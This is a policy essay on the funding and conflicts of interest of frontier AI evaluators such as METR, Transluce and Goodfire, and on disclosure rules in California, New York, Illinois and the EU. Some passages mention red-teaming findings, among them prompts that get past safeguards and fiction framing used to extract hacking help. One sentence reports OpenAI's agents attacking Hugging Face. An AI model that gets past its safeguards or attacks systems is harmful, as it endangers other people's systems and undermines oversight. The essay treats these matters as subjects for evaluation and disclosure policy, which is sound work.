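METR takes free tokens from developers but refuses money from them or their employees. It uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. If a developer withdrew its tokens after a critical report, METR would have to find money to replace them, even if it never tested that developer's models again.

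Transluce accepts donations from developers' employees, and its promise to take no payment from OpenAI covers only the pilot. It also offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, and developers are natural customers for it. If a developer paid a lot for Docent, the letter's rule against other significant business would apply, so evaluators with products should say whether the companies they assess are paying customers.

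Apollo Research has taken industry money through the AI Safety Fund. Because the fund pools its donors' money, Apollo depends less on any single developer than it would with a direct grant.

Goodfire, a for-profit company, raised $50 million in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. Menlo Ventures, which led the round, is also a major investor in Anthropic. Even if Goodfire refused all fees from OpenAI, it would still have owners who would gain if Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, did well. METR and Transluce are nonprofits with no shareholders, so they can't have this conflict. The letter says frontier developers should not own evaluators, but it doesn't say whether a small stake counts as ownership.

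Evaluators' staff can have a conflict of interest if they still hold shares in a developer they used to work for. Tech Policy Press points out that many people with the right skills come from AI companies and often can't sell their shares for some time. Someone who joined an evaluator last year may therefore have much of their savings in the company they now assess, without having chosen to keep the shares. The evaluator can give that person other work or disclose the holding, but it can't make them sell shares that have no open market.

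### METR's finances

METR can afford its policy because donors have been generous. It received a reported $13.6 million in contributions in 2024, and in August 2026 it reported roughly $71 million in commitments. The two figures are not directly comparable, because commitments are promises that may be spread over several years, but METR's resources have clearly grown a great deal.

The donors are harder to identify. In October 2024 METR announced about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a program run from the nonprofit TED that pools large gifts from groups of donors. The announcement names the intermediary but doesn't show how much each donor gave. For the $71 million, a reader would want to know who made the largest pledges and whether those donors can withdraw them. The public copy of METR's tax return probably won't name the donors.

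The growth in funding makes METR less dependent on any one small donor. But Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that it still struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR in 2022, so a rule against hiring from developers would have excluded her. It would also make METR's staff shortage worse.

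### Donors who own part of a developer

An evaluator that refuses developers' money may still depend on people whose wealth comes from a developer. In May 2021 Anthropic announced a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn, with Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, among the other investors. All three have since paid for AI safety work through their own foundations or funds. The announcement does not show what each of them holds today.

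Some of this money can be traced to SecureBio, which is reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report. The $37,000 grant from Coefficient Giving links SecureBio to Moskovitz, and its grant from the AI Safety Fund links it to Tallinn and Schmidt. The $37,000 is too small to matter much. Outsiders can't judge the other link without knowing the amounts.

Each intermediary usually dilutes the financial tie. Suppose a shareholder provides 60% of a pooled fund, and the fund provides 30% of an evaluator's income. If the fund treats all its money alike, about 18% of the evaluator's income comes from the shareholder. The evaluator could survive losing that 18%, but it could lose the full 30% if the fund's managers followed the shareholder's wishes. The 18% figure can therefore understate the shareholder's influence.

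A shareholder's tie to a developer can matter even if the shareholder never interferes. When a foundation owns shares in a developer, it has more to give away if they rise. The groups Moskovitz's money supports could therefore benefit from the Anthropic shares in his foundation, though he may well be right that the shares bring him "no personal benefit". Donations from employees have a similar effect. Anthropic employees supplied 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue. If their shares halved in value and they cut their gifts in proportion, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue.

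One evaluation is unlikely to move a company's value much. A large effect is more plausible around a share sale, and NDTV reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR published its assessment of the company's AI research. METR's ban on donations from developers' employees removes one financial tie to those companies, but it doesn't cover outside investors who donate.

These donors have a reasonable defence, but it relies on their motives, which readers can't check. Many of them fund evaluators because they think AI is dangerous, and some have paid for tests that could embarrass a company they invested in. An investor who wanted only good news would have cheaper options than a nonprofit that publishes its criticism. Still, a donor can sincerely want careful testing while hoping that a favourite company does well.

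The donors' shared outlook has also drawn criticism. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it will do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. A shared belief that AI could be catastrophic might make an evaluator too harsh, while the shares in Anthropic might make it too lenient. These biases needn't cancel out, because an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of AI in general and still favor one company over its rivals.

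### Bak-Coleman's critique

Joe Bak-Coleman combined several of these concerns in two essays. The first, from 28 November 2026, argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that the charities create supposedly independent evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He gives the example of Page Hedley, who advised OpenAI on policy, directed an AI programme at Longview Philanthropy and now runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. He asks whether readers would trust a group called "Cleaner Futures" to assess oil companies if the group's money came from a charity funded by oil investors.

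The comparison is effective, and the network of ties Bak-Coleman describes is real. But a link between two organisations doesn't show that either has influenced the other, and a former employee may know where to look for problems. Bak-Coleman accepts that individuals may have sold their shares or changed their minds, but his argument is about whether the public can trust the structure as a whole.

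People involved in the project responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. He criticizes that standard in his second essay, from 3 December. He complains that it runs to about 19 pages without engaging with the large literature on conflicts of interest, whereas the equivalent policy for medical journal editors is about a page long. He imagines an evaluator who gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, takes funding from a charity belonging to one of the company's investors, and accepts a job offer from the company during the evaluation. He says no specific question in the checklist would catch any of this.

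That claim is narrower than it seems, because Section 2.4 also has a general rule on potential conflicts of interest, and a job offer from the company under assessment is plainly one. The hypothetical evaluator could answer every specific question truthfully and still break the general rule by staying silent about the offer. The general rule's weakness is that it leaves the evaluator to decide what is relevant.

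#### Employment

Two METR cases show why that decision matters. Bak-Coleman cites METR's own list of disclosures as evidence of the job talks between Anthropic and one of its assessors, so METR told readers more than the question about simultaneous employment required. But according to Bak-Coleman, the checklist for METR's Frontier Risk Report doesn't mention that Tom Cunningham, who worked on the report, had recently left OpenAI.

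Past consulting can go unmentioned in the same way. Luke Hewitt advised OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and OpenAI credited him in the GPT-4o system card. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on mental health that evaluated GPT-4o. Persuasion and mental health are different subjects, so the tie may have had no effect, but readers could reasonably expect to be told about it.

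Scientific journals commonly handle this by asking about interests held within a fixed period. *PNAS*, for example, counts those from the previous 48 months. Adding the same question to AEF-1 would take very little effort and would have covered Cunningham's case. It would not bar former employees, so it wouldn't make METR's hiring problem worse. Disclosure could close most of the gap for past jobs.

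A pending job offer is different, because the person still has something to gain from the result. Readers who know about the offer can be more cautious, but they can't tell which judgments it affected. The evaluator should take that person off the assessment, or the person should postpone the job talks until the assessment is over.

#### Family and competitors

Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 is too lenient about family, friends and colleagues. Shares held by a spouse or a dependant are the most obvious family interest, but in his hypothetical case the checklist would miss a sister's. A broader question could reveal more of these ties without requiring evaluators to name anyone. An evaluator could say that a team member has a close relative who works for the developer, and that the team member didn't score the results. METR's disclosure about its staff's personal relationships shows that evaluators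 can report such ties while protecting people's privacy.

He also objects, correctly, that section 2.2 bans control by the developer under test but not by its competitors. OpenAI could control an organisation that evaluates Anthropic without breaking that clause, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. The September letter fills much of this gap for embedded evaluators by saying that no frontier developer should own or govern them. Disclosing a small stake helps readers see which way the evaluator might lean. But disclosing that a rival controls the evaluator would do little to make the findings credible, so AEF-1 should forbid such control.

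Goodfire's case falls between the two. Bak-Coleman says that if Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them when it reports on OpenAI but would not stop it from doing the work. That seems sensible for a small stake, provided Goodfire publishes its size and whether it comes with a board seat or voting rights.

#### Donors' shares

Bak-Coleman's complaint that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies is fair, though the general rule on conflicts could cover a stake that the evaluator knew about. Evaluators often won't know about a stake unless the donor tells them. A foundation may publish its investments, but a private individual usually doesn't, and a pooled fund may not name all its contributors.

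Disclosure could still close much of this gap if evaluators asked their largest donors about their holdings as a condition of accepting a gift. Some donors might refuse or give elsewhere. After its recent fundraising, METR could risk losing a donor more easily than a new organisation with two or three supporters. Even with full disclosure, an evaluator would still depend on its largest donors, so it would also need enough unconnected sources of income to keep operating if it lost any one of them.

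#### Future access

The hope of future access to unreleased models is the hardest conflict of interest for evaluators to resolve by themselves. Every evaluator that needs such models has this conflict, so disclosing it would add the same sentence to every report without helping readers tell a cautious evaluator from a bold one.

In their study of who controls the resources for evaluations, Adan and colleagues count a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for the period it covers. They count credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. By that measure, METR controls its money, only partly controls its free tokens, and has even less control over its access to unreleased models.

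Adan and colleagues studied 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams were at most partly independent if they designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, data, funding and model access they needed. Those projects had far less money than METR and often tested how well AI systems handled African languages, so the finding doesn't apply directly to METR. But METR's $71 million can't buy early access to a model that a developer won't share. Adan and colleagues also note that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access. It can show whether a particular test was adequate, but not whether the evaluator will be able to run the next one.

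In its letter, the Forum comes closer to the problem by asking developers not to retaliate. Retaliation by lawsuit or cancelled contract would be visible, but a developer that doesn't invite an evaluator back needn't give a reason, and it might have an innocent one, such as wanting a specialist in another subject. Evaluators could publish a record of the access they asked for and didn't get, which would help outsiders notice a pattern over several years. Removing the incentive would require someone other than the developer to decide who tests the next model, and evaluators can't impose that.

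## What does the law require to be disclosed?

By late 2026, California, New York, Illinois and the EU had adopted rules for developers of the most capable AI models. All four sets of rules address outside testing or auditing in some way, but none appears to require developers to publish what they paid outside testers.

These rules treat tests and audits differently. Testers such as SecureBio and Apollo Research study what a model can do, while auditors check whether the developer has followed its own safety procedures and the law. The strictest disclosure rules are in Illinois and apply to auditors.

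| Instrument | Outsider's name | Payment or conflicts | Who gets the information | Permitted omissions | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice (tests) | Goes to the AI Office, but need not be public | No specific duty to state them | AI Office, with a summary for the public where necessary | Sensitive commercial details and anything that would weaken safeguards, in the summary only | Duties August 2025, enforcement August 2026 |
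| California SB 53 (tests) | Not required | Not required | Public | Trade secrets, and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (tests) | Probably not required | Probably not required | Public | Probably similar to SB 53 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (annual audit) | Audit staff | Staff conflicts, but not the fee | Public and state officials | Same as SB 53 | January 2028 |
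| California SB 813 (voluntary designation of auditors) | Goes to a state agency | Relevant changes in funding | State agency and Legislature | Same as SB 53 | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 (auditor registry) | Public, but not linked to clients | Bans some conflicts, with no duty to publish the rest | Public registry; the audit report goes to the developer | Trade secrets in the auditor's procedures | January 2029 |
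| White House Accord (voluntary) | Unspecified in the published pledge | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | September 2026 |

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building (SB 53)*. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these companies to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

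A developer could probably satisfy that last requirement by writing that two outside organisations had tested the model for hacking and biological risks. It wouldn't have to name them or state their fees, how long they had access to the model or their ties to the company. OpenAI therefore discloses more than California requires when it names four testers in a system card.

A developer that redacts information must describe what kind it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. But it can leave out a tester's name without explanation, because the law doesn't require it to disclose the name.

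A developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Calling a tester "independent" while owning a large stake in it might break this rule, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith.

The public learns even less about models that a developer uses only internally. The developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for these models, normally every three months, and these summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Transluce cannot publish its findings on OpenAI's internal-only models, and California officials would see them only if OpenAI chose to include them in its summary.

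New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as very similar in scope and substance, apart from the Illinois audits, so New York's law will probably reveal about as much about outside testers as California's does.

### Illinois's annual audit

Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026 and became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect in January 2027 but the audits start a year later. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

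The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), a Senate amendment of 19 May, sets out the audit in detail. The enacted wording may differ, but Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, lists the same 30-day publication deadline and a similar ban on financial interests in its summary of the law.

Under the amendment, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, but payment can't depend on the results. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other. If Anthropic still holds its shares in Goodfire, for example, Goodfire couldn't audit Anthropic. It could still audit OpenAI, because the ban doesn't cover stakes that a developer's rivals hold in the auditor.

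The auditor's report must list the staff who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and the firm's procedures for managing conflicts. It must also explain the auditor's methods and the kind of information it reviewed. The developer has 30 days to publish the report with permitted redactions, along with a summary of the findings.

This is the fullest disclosure of an outsider's ties in any of these laws, but it concentrates on individuals and leaves out the firm's income. Readers would learn that an auditor used to work for the developer, though they might not learn that the developer supplied half the firm's revenue. The report doesn't have to state the fee either.

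The audit checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements, including by following its published safety framework. A firm that only tests a model for hacking skills isn't doing this audit. For testers, the amendment repeats California's wording about the "extent" of third-party involvement.

State officials may see little more than the public does. The developer sends the redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. They can also request a copy, but the amendment lets the developer redact that too. If officials obtain an unredacted copy, the state's freedom of information law doesn't apply to it.

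The amendment also requires large developers to tell the state who owns them. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of the company, while a publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more. These filings could reveal some investors who also fund evaluators, but someone with a $2 billion stake in a $50 billion private company would own only 4% and would not be listed. The agency publishes the names of developers that have filed, but the amendment is unclear about whether the agency must also publish the owners' names.

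### California's rules for auditors

California passed two more laws in September 2026. They regulate firms that audit developers but do not require developers to hire an auditor.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, a state agency must publish the criteria for designation and develop procedures for deciding whether to suspend or end a designation. The agency must consider how well an applicant manages conflicts of interest. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which allows these organisations to charge the companies they assess at market rates, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

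A designated organisation files an annual report with the agency and the Legislature, starting at least a year after its designation. The report describes any changes to its sources of funding that bear on its independence. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring an evaluator to disclose its donors. But the requirement covers only changes in funding, so someone who reads only the report might learn that one donor had left but not who the others were. The law doesn't require the agency to publish the reports.

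AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors from 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists what auditors must supply, including a business name, certifications, the laws they audit under, a description of up to 500 words and their standard procedures. The list doesn't include clients, fees or owners. The auditor gives its report to the company it audited, and the law doesn't require that company to publish it.

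The rules on employment are stronger than the rules on disclosure. People working on an audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company. An audit firm also can't assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the company in the previous 12 months.

For audits the law covers, the ban on job negotiations would rule out talks like those between Anthropic and a METR team member in autumn 2026. The ban doesn't prevent an auditor from starting such talks the day after the audit ends. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months afterwards, but legislators removed that rule.

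AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls, processes or systems a developer needs in order to comply with state law. Many tests of dangerous abilities, and perhaps METR's research assessments, fall outside that definition. A testing firm could therefore stay outside the registry even after 2029.

### The EU Code and the AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale harm from weapons and loss of control over AI. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Companies can use other methods if they can show that these meet the law, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025.

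A company that signs the Code normally has to have qualified, independent outsiders test its model. It can skip these tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 working days, finds no qualified evaluator. The Code comes closer than SB 53 to making outside testing compulsory.

The developer must then give the AI Office a model report that explains the choice of evaluator and the access and resources the evaluator received. The report also includes any available reports by the evaluator, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluator may send the details of its access directly to the AI Office.

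The developer only has to publish a summary of its risk assessment and safeguards, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken its safeguards, and it doesn't have to name the evaluator.

The AI Office also plans to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. In July 2026 it presented a proposal to 19 organisations with experience of testing AI. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published that October, says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office says its views may change.

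Scores could be more informative than the label "independent", since a firm that gets 5% of its income from a developer is in a different position from one that gets 60%. But the Commission didn't promise in its announcement to publish individual scores. The Office also has a contract with METR, an evaluator it might have to score, so outsiders would have good reason to want the scores and the reasoning behind them.

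### The White House Accord and pending bills

The White House Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Its promise of "an independent external auditor or evaluator" leaves open who chooses and pays the auditor, what makes it independent, and whether anyone must publish its name or findings.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) describes growing support among policymakers, companies and campaigners for outside assessment. The options under discussion include state-designated auditors, a single testing body and government approval before release. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed that the Energy Department test advanced systems. Senator John Hickenlooper's VET AI Act, first introduced in 2024, would have NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors. If a government department did the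 testing, freedom of information law would largely determine what the public could see.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, includes a Michigan bill among state measures that focus on publishing developers' safety frameworks. Virginia had enacted a law on independent verification organisations by August, according to Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026).

### A release in California and the EU

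Suppose Alder, the fictional developer, releases a model in California and the EU in March 2027. Alder is large enough for SB 53's main duties to apply, and it has signed the EU Code. It pays Kestrel, a fictional testing company, $400,000 to spend 12 working days checking whether the model can hack into computer networks. The fee is 40% of Kestrel's $1 million annual income. One of Kestrel's testers worked at Alder until eight months ago.

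| Fact | Must the public learn it? | Would an official learn it? |
|---|---|---|
| An outside firm took part | Yes, from Alder's report under SB 53 | Yes |
| The firm was Kestrel | No | Yes, the AI Office would |
| Kestrel had 12 days of access | No | The AI Office should, from the account of access and resources |
| Alder paid $400,000 | No | Only if the AI Office asked or someone volunteered it |
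| The fee was 40% of Kestrel's income | No | Only if the AI Office asked or someone volunteered it |
| A tester recently worked for Alder | No | Only if the AI Office asked or someone volunteered it |
| What Kestrel found | In Alder's summary, at most | In the model report, with Kestrel's own report if confidentiality terms allow |

California officials would not automatically learn more about Kestrel than the public does. The AI Office would know much more, but not necessarily what share of Kestrel's income came from Alder, which is probably the most useful fact for judging Kestrel's independence. The planned scoring system might lead the Office to ask for that figure.

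If Alder could hire Kestrel for a compliance audit in Illinois in 2028, the published report would have to list the audit staff and their conflicts of interest, but it still wouldn't have to state Kestrel's fee.

If Kestrel did a covered audit in California in 2029, AB 1405 would bar it from using someone who had left Alder eight months earlier, provided that person had material responsibility at Alder for the subject of the audit. But a simple test of the model's hacking skills probably wouldn't count as a covered audit.

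### Grants to researchers

None of these instruments requires funders or researchers to disclose grants for AI safety work. If Alder gave a university $2 million to study deceptive AI, SB 53 wouldn't require either of them to disclose it. Americans would learn of the grant mainly from the parties' announcements or, if a charity was involved, possibly from its tax filings.

A grant could matter indirectly if its recipient also assesses AI models. The AI Office might count it when judging whether an evaluator depends financially on the developer, and a designated organisation in California might have to report it as a change in funding. In both cases, the information would go to officials. A researcher who only publishes papers would have no duty to report the grant to them.

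### Are the duties too weak?

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that SB 53 relies too heavily on what developers say about themselves. Its *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) cites a report that California's governor commissioned, which warned that "transparency alone is insufficient" and pointed to tobacco companies' success in distorting public understanding. The group fears that without strong outside verification, the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly calls the law foundational but limited.

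A 2025 draft of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits starting in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Legislators dropped the requirement before passing the bill. Illinois then adopted an audit requirement that starts in 2028.

In Europe, the think tank interface recommended that the Code require third-party assessment unless a four-week search found no qualified assessor. The final Code includes a similar exception, with a search of about the same length, but also exempts models that are similarly safe to earlier ones. The group also wanted the AI Office to accredit assessors.

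The Future of Life Institute is concerned instead about the experts whom the European Commission may appoint to test models on its behalf. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, notes that the March 2026 draft covers contracts and certain other ties from the previous 12 months, but omits research funding and access to computing. The draft doesn't require the experts to declare their conflicts of interest or the Commission to publish what they find.

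Uuk contrasts this with the EU's medicines and food safety agencies, which publish their experts' declarations of interest. The food agency's declarations cover five years. He recommends that AI experts' declarations be public, cover three years and include close relatives' interests, and that experts wait 12 months before they can work for an AI developer. To avoid excluding too many qualified people at first, he would allow experts to come directly from industry until August 2028. That is a sensible compromise in a small field, because the declarations would still show readers an expert's recent industry job.

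Weak audits could also do harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system may protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. California reduced one version of this risk in SB 813. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed the state's standards, but the audit doesn't settle the case.

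### Are they too costly or risky?

Companies that operate across the United States may have to follow several overlapping laws. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging "patchwork" of state rules. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, partly for fear that it would slow innovation, according to CSIS. But the state laws are similar, which reduces the burden, and SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing audits where possible to avoid duplication.

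At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because no objective standards existed for judging auditors' quality, according to Citizen Portal. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". The head of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, compared AI audits to the financial audits that businesses already rely on.

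Bennett's objection has some merit. The final law requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so an auditor could register before good ones exist, though the 2029 start date gives the state time to develop them. Her argument is less persuasive against disclosing an auditor's conflicts of interest, since readers need that information even more when they have no agreed standard for judging the auditor's work.

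Audits also expose secrets to more people. The Illinois amendment lets developers require auditors to work on company premises, limit the notes they take, and sign confidentiality agreements. These protections address much of the security concern, though limits on notes could make it harder for an auditor to defend a disputed finding.

Illinois developers don't have to hire an auditor until 2028, which gives them a long time to prepare. But in September 2026 Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

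## Which reasons for withholding names and terms hold up?

California and Illinois let developers leave trade secrets and dangerous details out of what they publish, and funders and governments have their own reasons for secrecy. Most of these reasons justify withholding some facts but not others. For example, a test that asks a model how to make a nerve agent should stay secret, but hiding who paid for the test doesn't make anyone safer. It helps to ask, for each layer of disclosure, what harm publishing it would do and whether a delay or a partial version would avoid that harm.

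### Selective disclosure

The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends "selective disclosure". Its guidance for evaluators, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (ISED is the government department that houses the institute), starts from maximum transparency and then lists three kinds of material that an evaluator may need to withhold:

- test data that contains dangerous information, such as instructions for making weapons
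- methods of getting past a model's safeguards
- test questions that developers could train future models on

Everything on this list concerns test design. The institute also wants evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, and it doesn't suggest an exception for tests on dangerous subjects.

An evaluator that keeps its test questions secret can still publish a model's score, the range of scores to expect on similar questions, how it wrote and checked the questions, and some invented examples. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, ISED puts the expected range at 74% to 89%.

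The institute distinguishes three audiences. The public gets enough to understand the result. Trusted bodies, such as governments and oversight organisations, can get more sensitive material under suitable controls. The developer may need detailed findings to fix the weaknesses. For example, if an evaluator finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards in 30 of 50 attempts, it could publish the 60% success rate, give the prompt to the developer, and share it with a safety institute that can check the fix.

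The scheme is sensible, though the institute has some stake in it. The scheme names the international network of safety institutes, to which the institute belongs, as a trusted recipient of sensitive results and a suitable keeper of secret tests. It also assumes that evaluators decide what to withhold, but contracts often give that decision to the developer.

The table below applies the same idea to eight common reasons for secrecy. "Terms" includes any right to edit or redact the report.

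| Reason for secrecy | Existence of the tie | Names | Amount | Terms | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets and unreleased products | Publish at launch | Publish at launch | Publish, or give a range | Publish at launch | Remove technical details |
| Dangerous biological or cyber details | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish | Withhold methods and test data |
| Attacks on people with access | Publish | Name the organisation now and its staff later | Publish | Leave out security arrangements | Publish |
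| National security | Publish, with rare exceptions | Publish, with rare exceptions | Publish a total | Publish a summary | Withhold classified evidence |
| Contamination of secret tests | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish | Publish scores but not questions |
| Grantees' privacy | Publish | Individuals may opt out | Give a range or total | Publish standard terms | Publish |
| Danger or retaliation | Publish a count | Withhold if there is a specific danger | Publish a total | Publish standard terms | Publish, without an author's name if necessary |
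| Candour in reviewing applicants | Publish | Name recipients and the panel | Publish | Publish the criteria | Withhold individual reviews |

### Trade secrets and unreleased products

Developers have a real concern about outsiders learning how their models work. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that it may be impossible to replicate a test exactly when the test depends on a company's intellectual property or on technical systems the company can't share securely. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that an evaluator who can see the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words may be able to work out parts of the model's design. Anthropic also worries that evaluators could carry know-how to its rivals.

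Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risk with protections common in other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and rooms where evaluators can read documents but not remove them. These protections make it safer to give an evaluator access, but somebody still has to decide what goes into the public report.

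Before a launch, even the existence of a test can be commercially sensitive. If an evaluator announced that it was testing a developer's next model, rivals would learn that a launch was probably near. That harm ends when the model comes out, so a short delay in disclosing the test and the evaluator's name is enough.

A competitor can learn almost nothing about a model from the size of a fee. An evaluator may reasonably want to keep its prices from rivals, but it could publish a range instead, such as "between 10% and 25% of our annual income".

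Trade secrecy is a particularly weak reason for hiding the terms of a test. Publishing a clause that lets a developer approve a report, for example, reveals nothing about how the model works. Some terms are already public without any obvious damage. Charnock and colleagues, citing Anthropic, report that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, and OpenAI has published excerpts from its contracts.

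Some findings contain technical secrets, and a developer can fairly ask an evaluator to remove those. A bad score may drive away customers, as any bad review would, but the right to protect trade secrets shouldn't cover hiding a score to avoid embarrassment.

### Dangerous details and secret tests

The case for withholding hazardous details is strong. To test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, an evaluator may need questions with correct, detailed answers, and that material would be useful to someone building the weapon. A full account of how testers got past a model's safeguards could show criminals how to do the same.

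Protecting sensitive security information doesn't require secrecy about money. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that helped investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, worked with records of a real intrusion, but its main source of income was public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Knowing this seems unlikely to help anyone attack a computer.

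Publishing a grant's stated purpose can occasionally create a security risk. For example, a grant title that describes a new way to evade the screening of DNA orders would help people find the weakness. The funder can instead use a broader description, such as "biosecurity", and still publish the recipient and the amount.

A finding can also be dangerous for a limited time. If an evaluator reports that a particular model helps with hacking when users phrase their requests as fiction, criminals will know which model to try. A responsible disclosure period, commonly 90 days in software security, can give the developer time to fix the weakness before publication. Delay works less well for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. The evaluator may then have to withhold the method permanently. It should still report that the safeguards failed, since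 businesses that use the model need to know.

Contamination is a separate problem. If test questions become public, developers may train later models on them, deliberately or by accident, and the scores will stop measuring ability. ISED warns that holding back a small part of a test may not be enough, because developers can use the published questions to generate similar ones for training. Evaluators have not agreed on how much to withhold.

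This is a good reason to hide questions, but it also makes disclosing the funder more important. When a test depends on secrecy, readers need to know who has a copy, as the FrontierMath dispute showed.

### People with access and classified work

An evaluator with deep access can learn things that criminals or foreign governments would pay for. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone who can retrain a model and study its safety filters may discover dangerous abilities and ways around the filters. Attackers could try to trick, bribe or threaten that person. A public list of everyone with a laptop from Anthropic, for example, would help attackers find targets.

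Naming the evaluating organisation adds little danger, because there are only a few dozen evaluators and attackers could guess most of the likely ones. The organisation can therefore disclose its name and the number of staff involved from the start. It can also describe conflicts of interest by role, for example by saying that one of six assessors used to work for the developer. Readers can't check an unnamed person's history, so the organisation should name its staff once their access ends, unless they face a specific threat. Staff will still know some secrets at that point, but they will no longer have accounts for attackers to steal.

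National security can justify more secrecy. Government testers may use classified weapons knowledge to write their questions, and even the subject of a test might reveal to an enemy what the government believes is possible. The Frontier Model Forum considers outside assessment particularly helpful in classified areas because developers may lack the necessary information.

In most cases, though, governments already announce which developers' models they test. Publishing how long a test lasted, or whether the developer could edit the report, would rarely help an enemy. An institute could name the model, say that it tested for chemical weapons risks and publish its overall judgment, while keeping the questions and evidence classified.

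The existence of a test should probably stay secret in a few cases. If intelligence officers had obtained a foreign company's unreleased model, announcing a test of it would reveal that they had it. For this kind of reason, US agencies sometimes refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists. The argument is easy to abuse because outsiders can't verify the danger, so a body with the right clearance, such as a legislative committee, needs to check it.

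### Grantees' privacy and reviewers' candour

A grant to an individual is often that person's salary. Publishing the name and amount then reveals their income to colleagues, landlords and future employers, and the page may stay online for decades. British charity accounting has long treated people and institutions differently. According to older guidance from Scotland's charity regulator (OSCR's *SORP Information Sheet 1*), charities had to name institutions that received grants but did not have to give details of grants to individuals.

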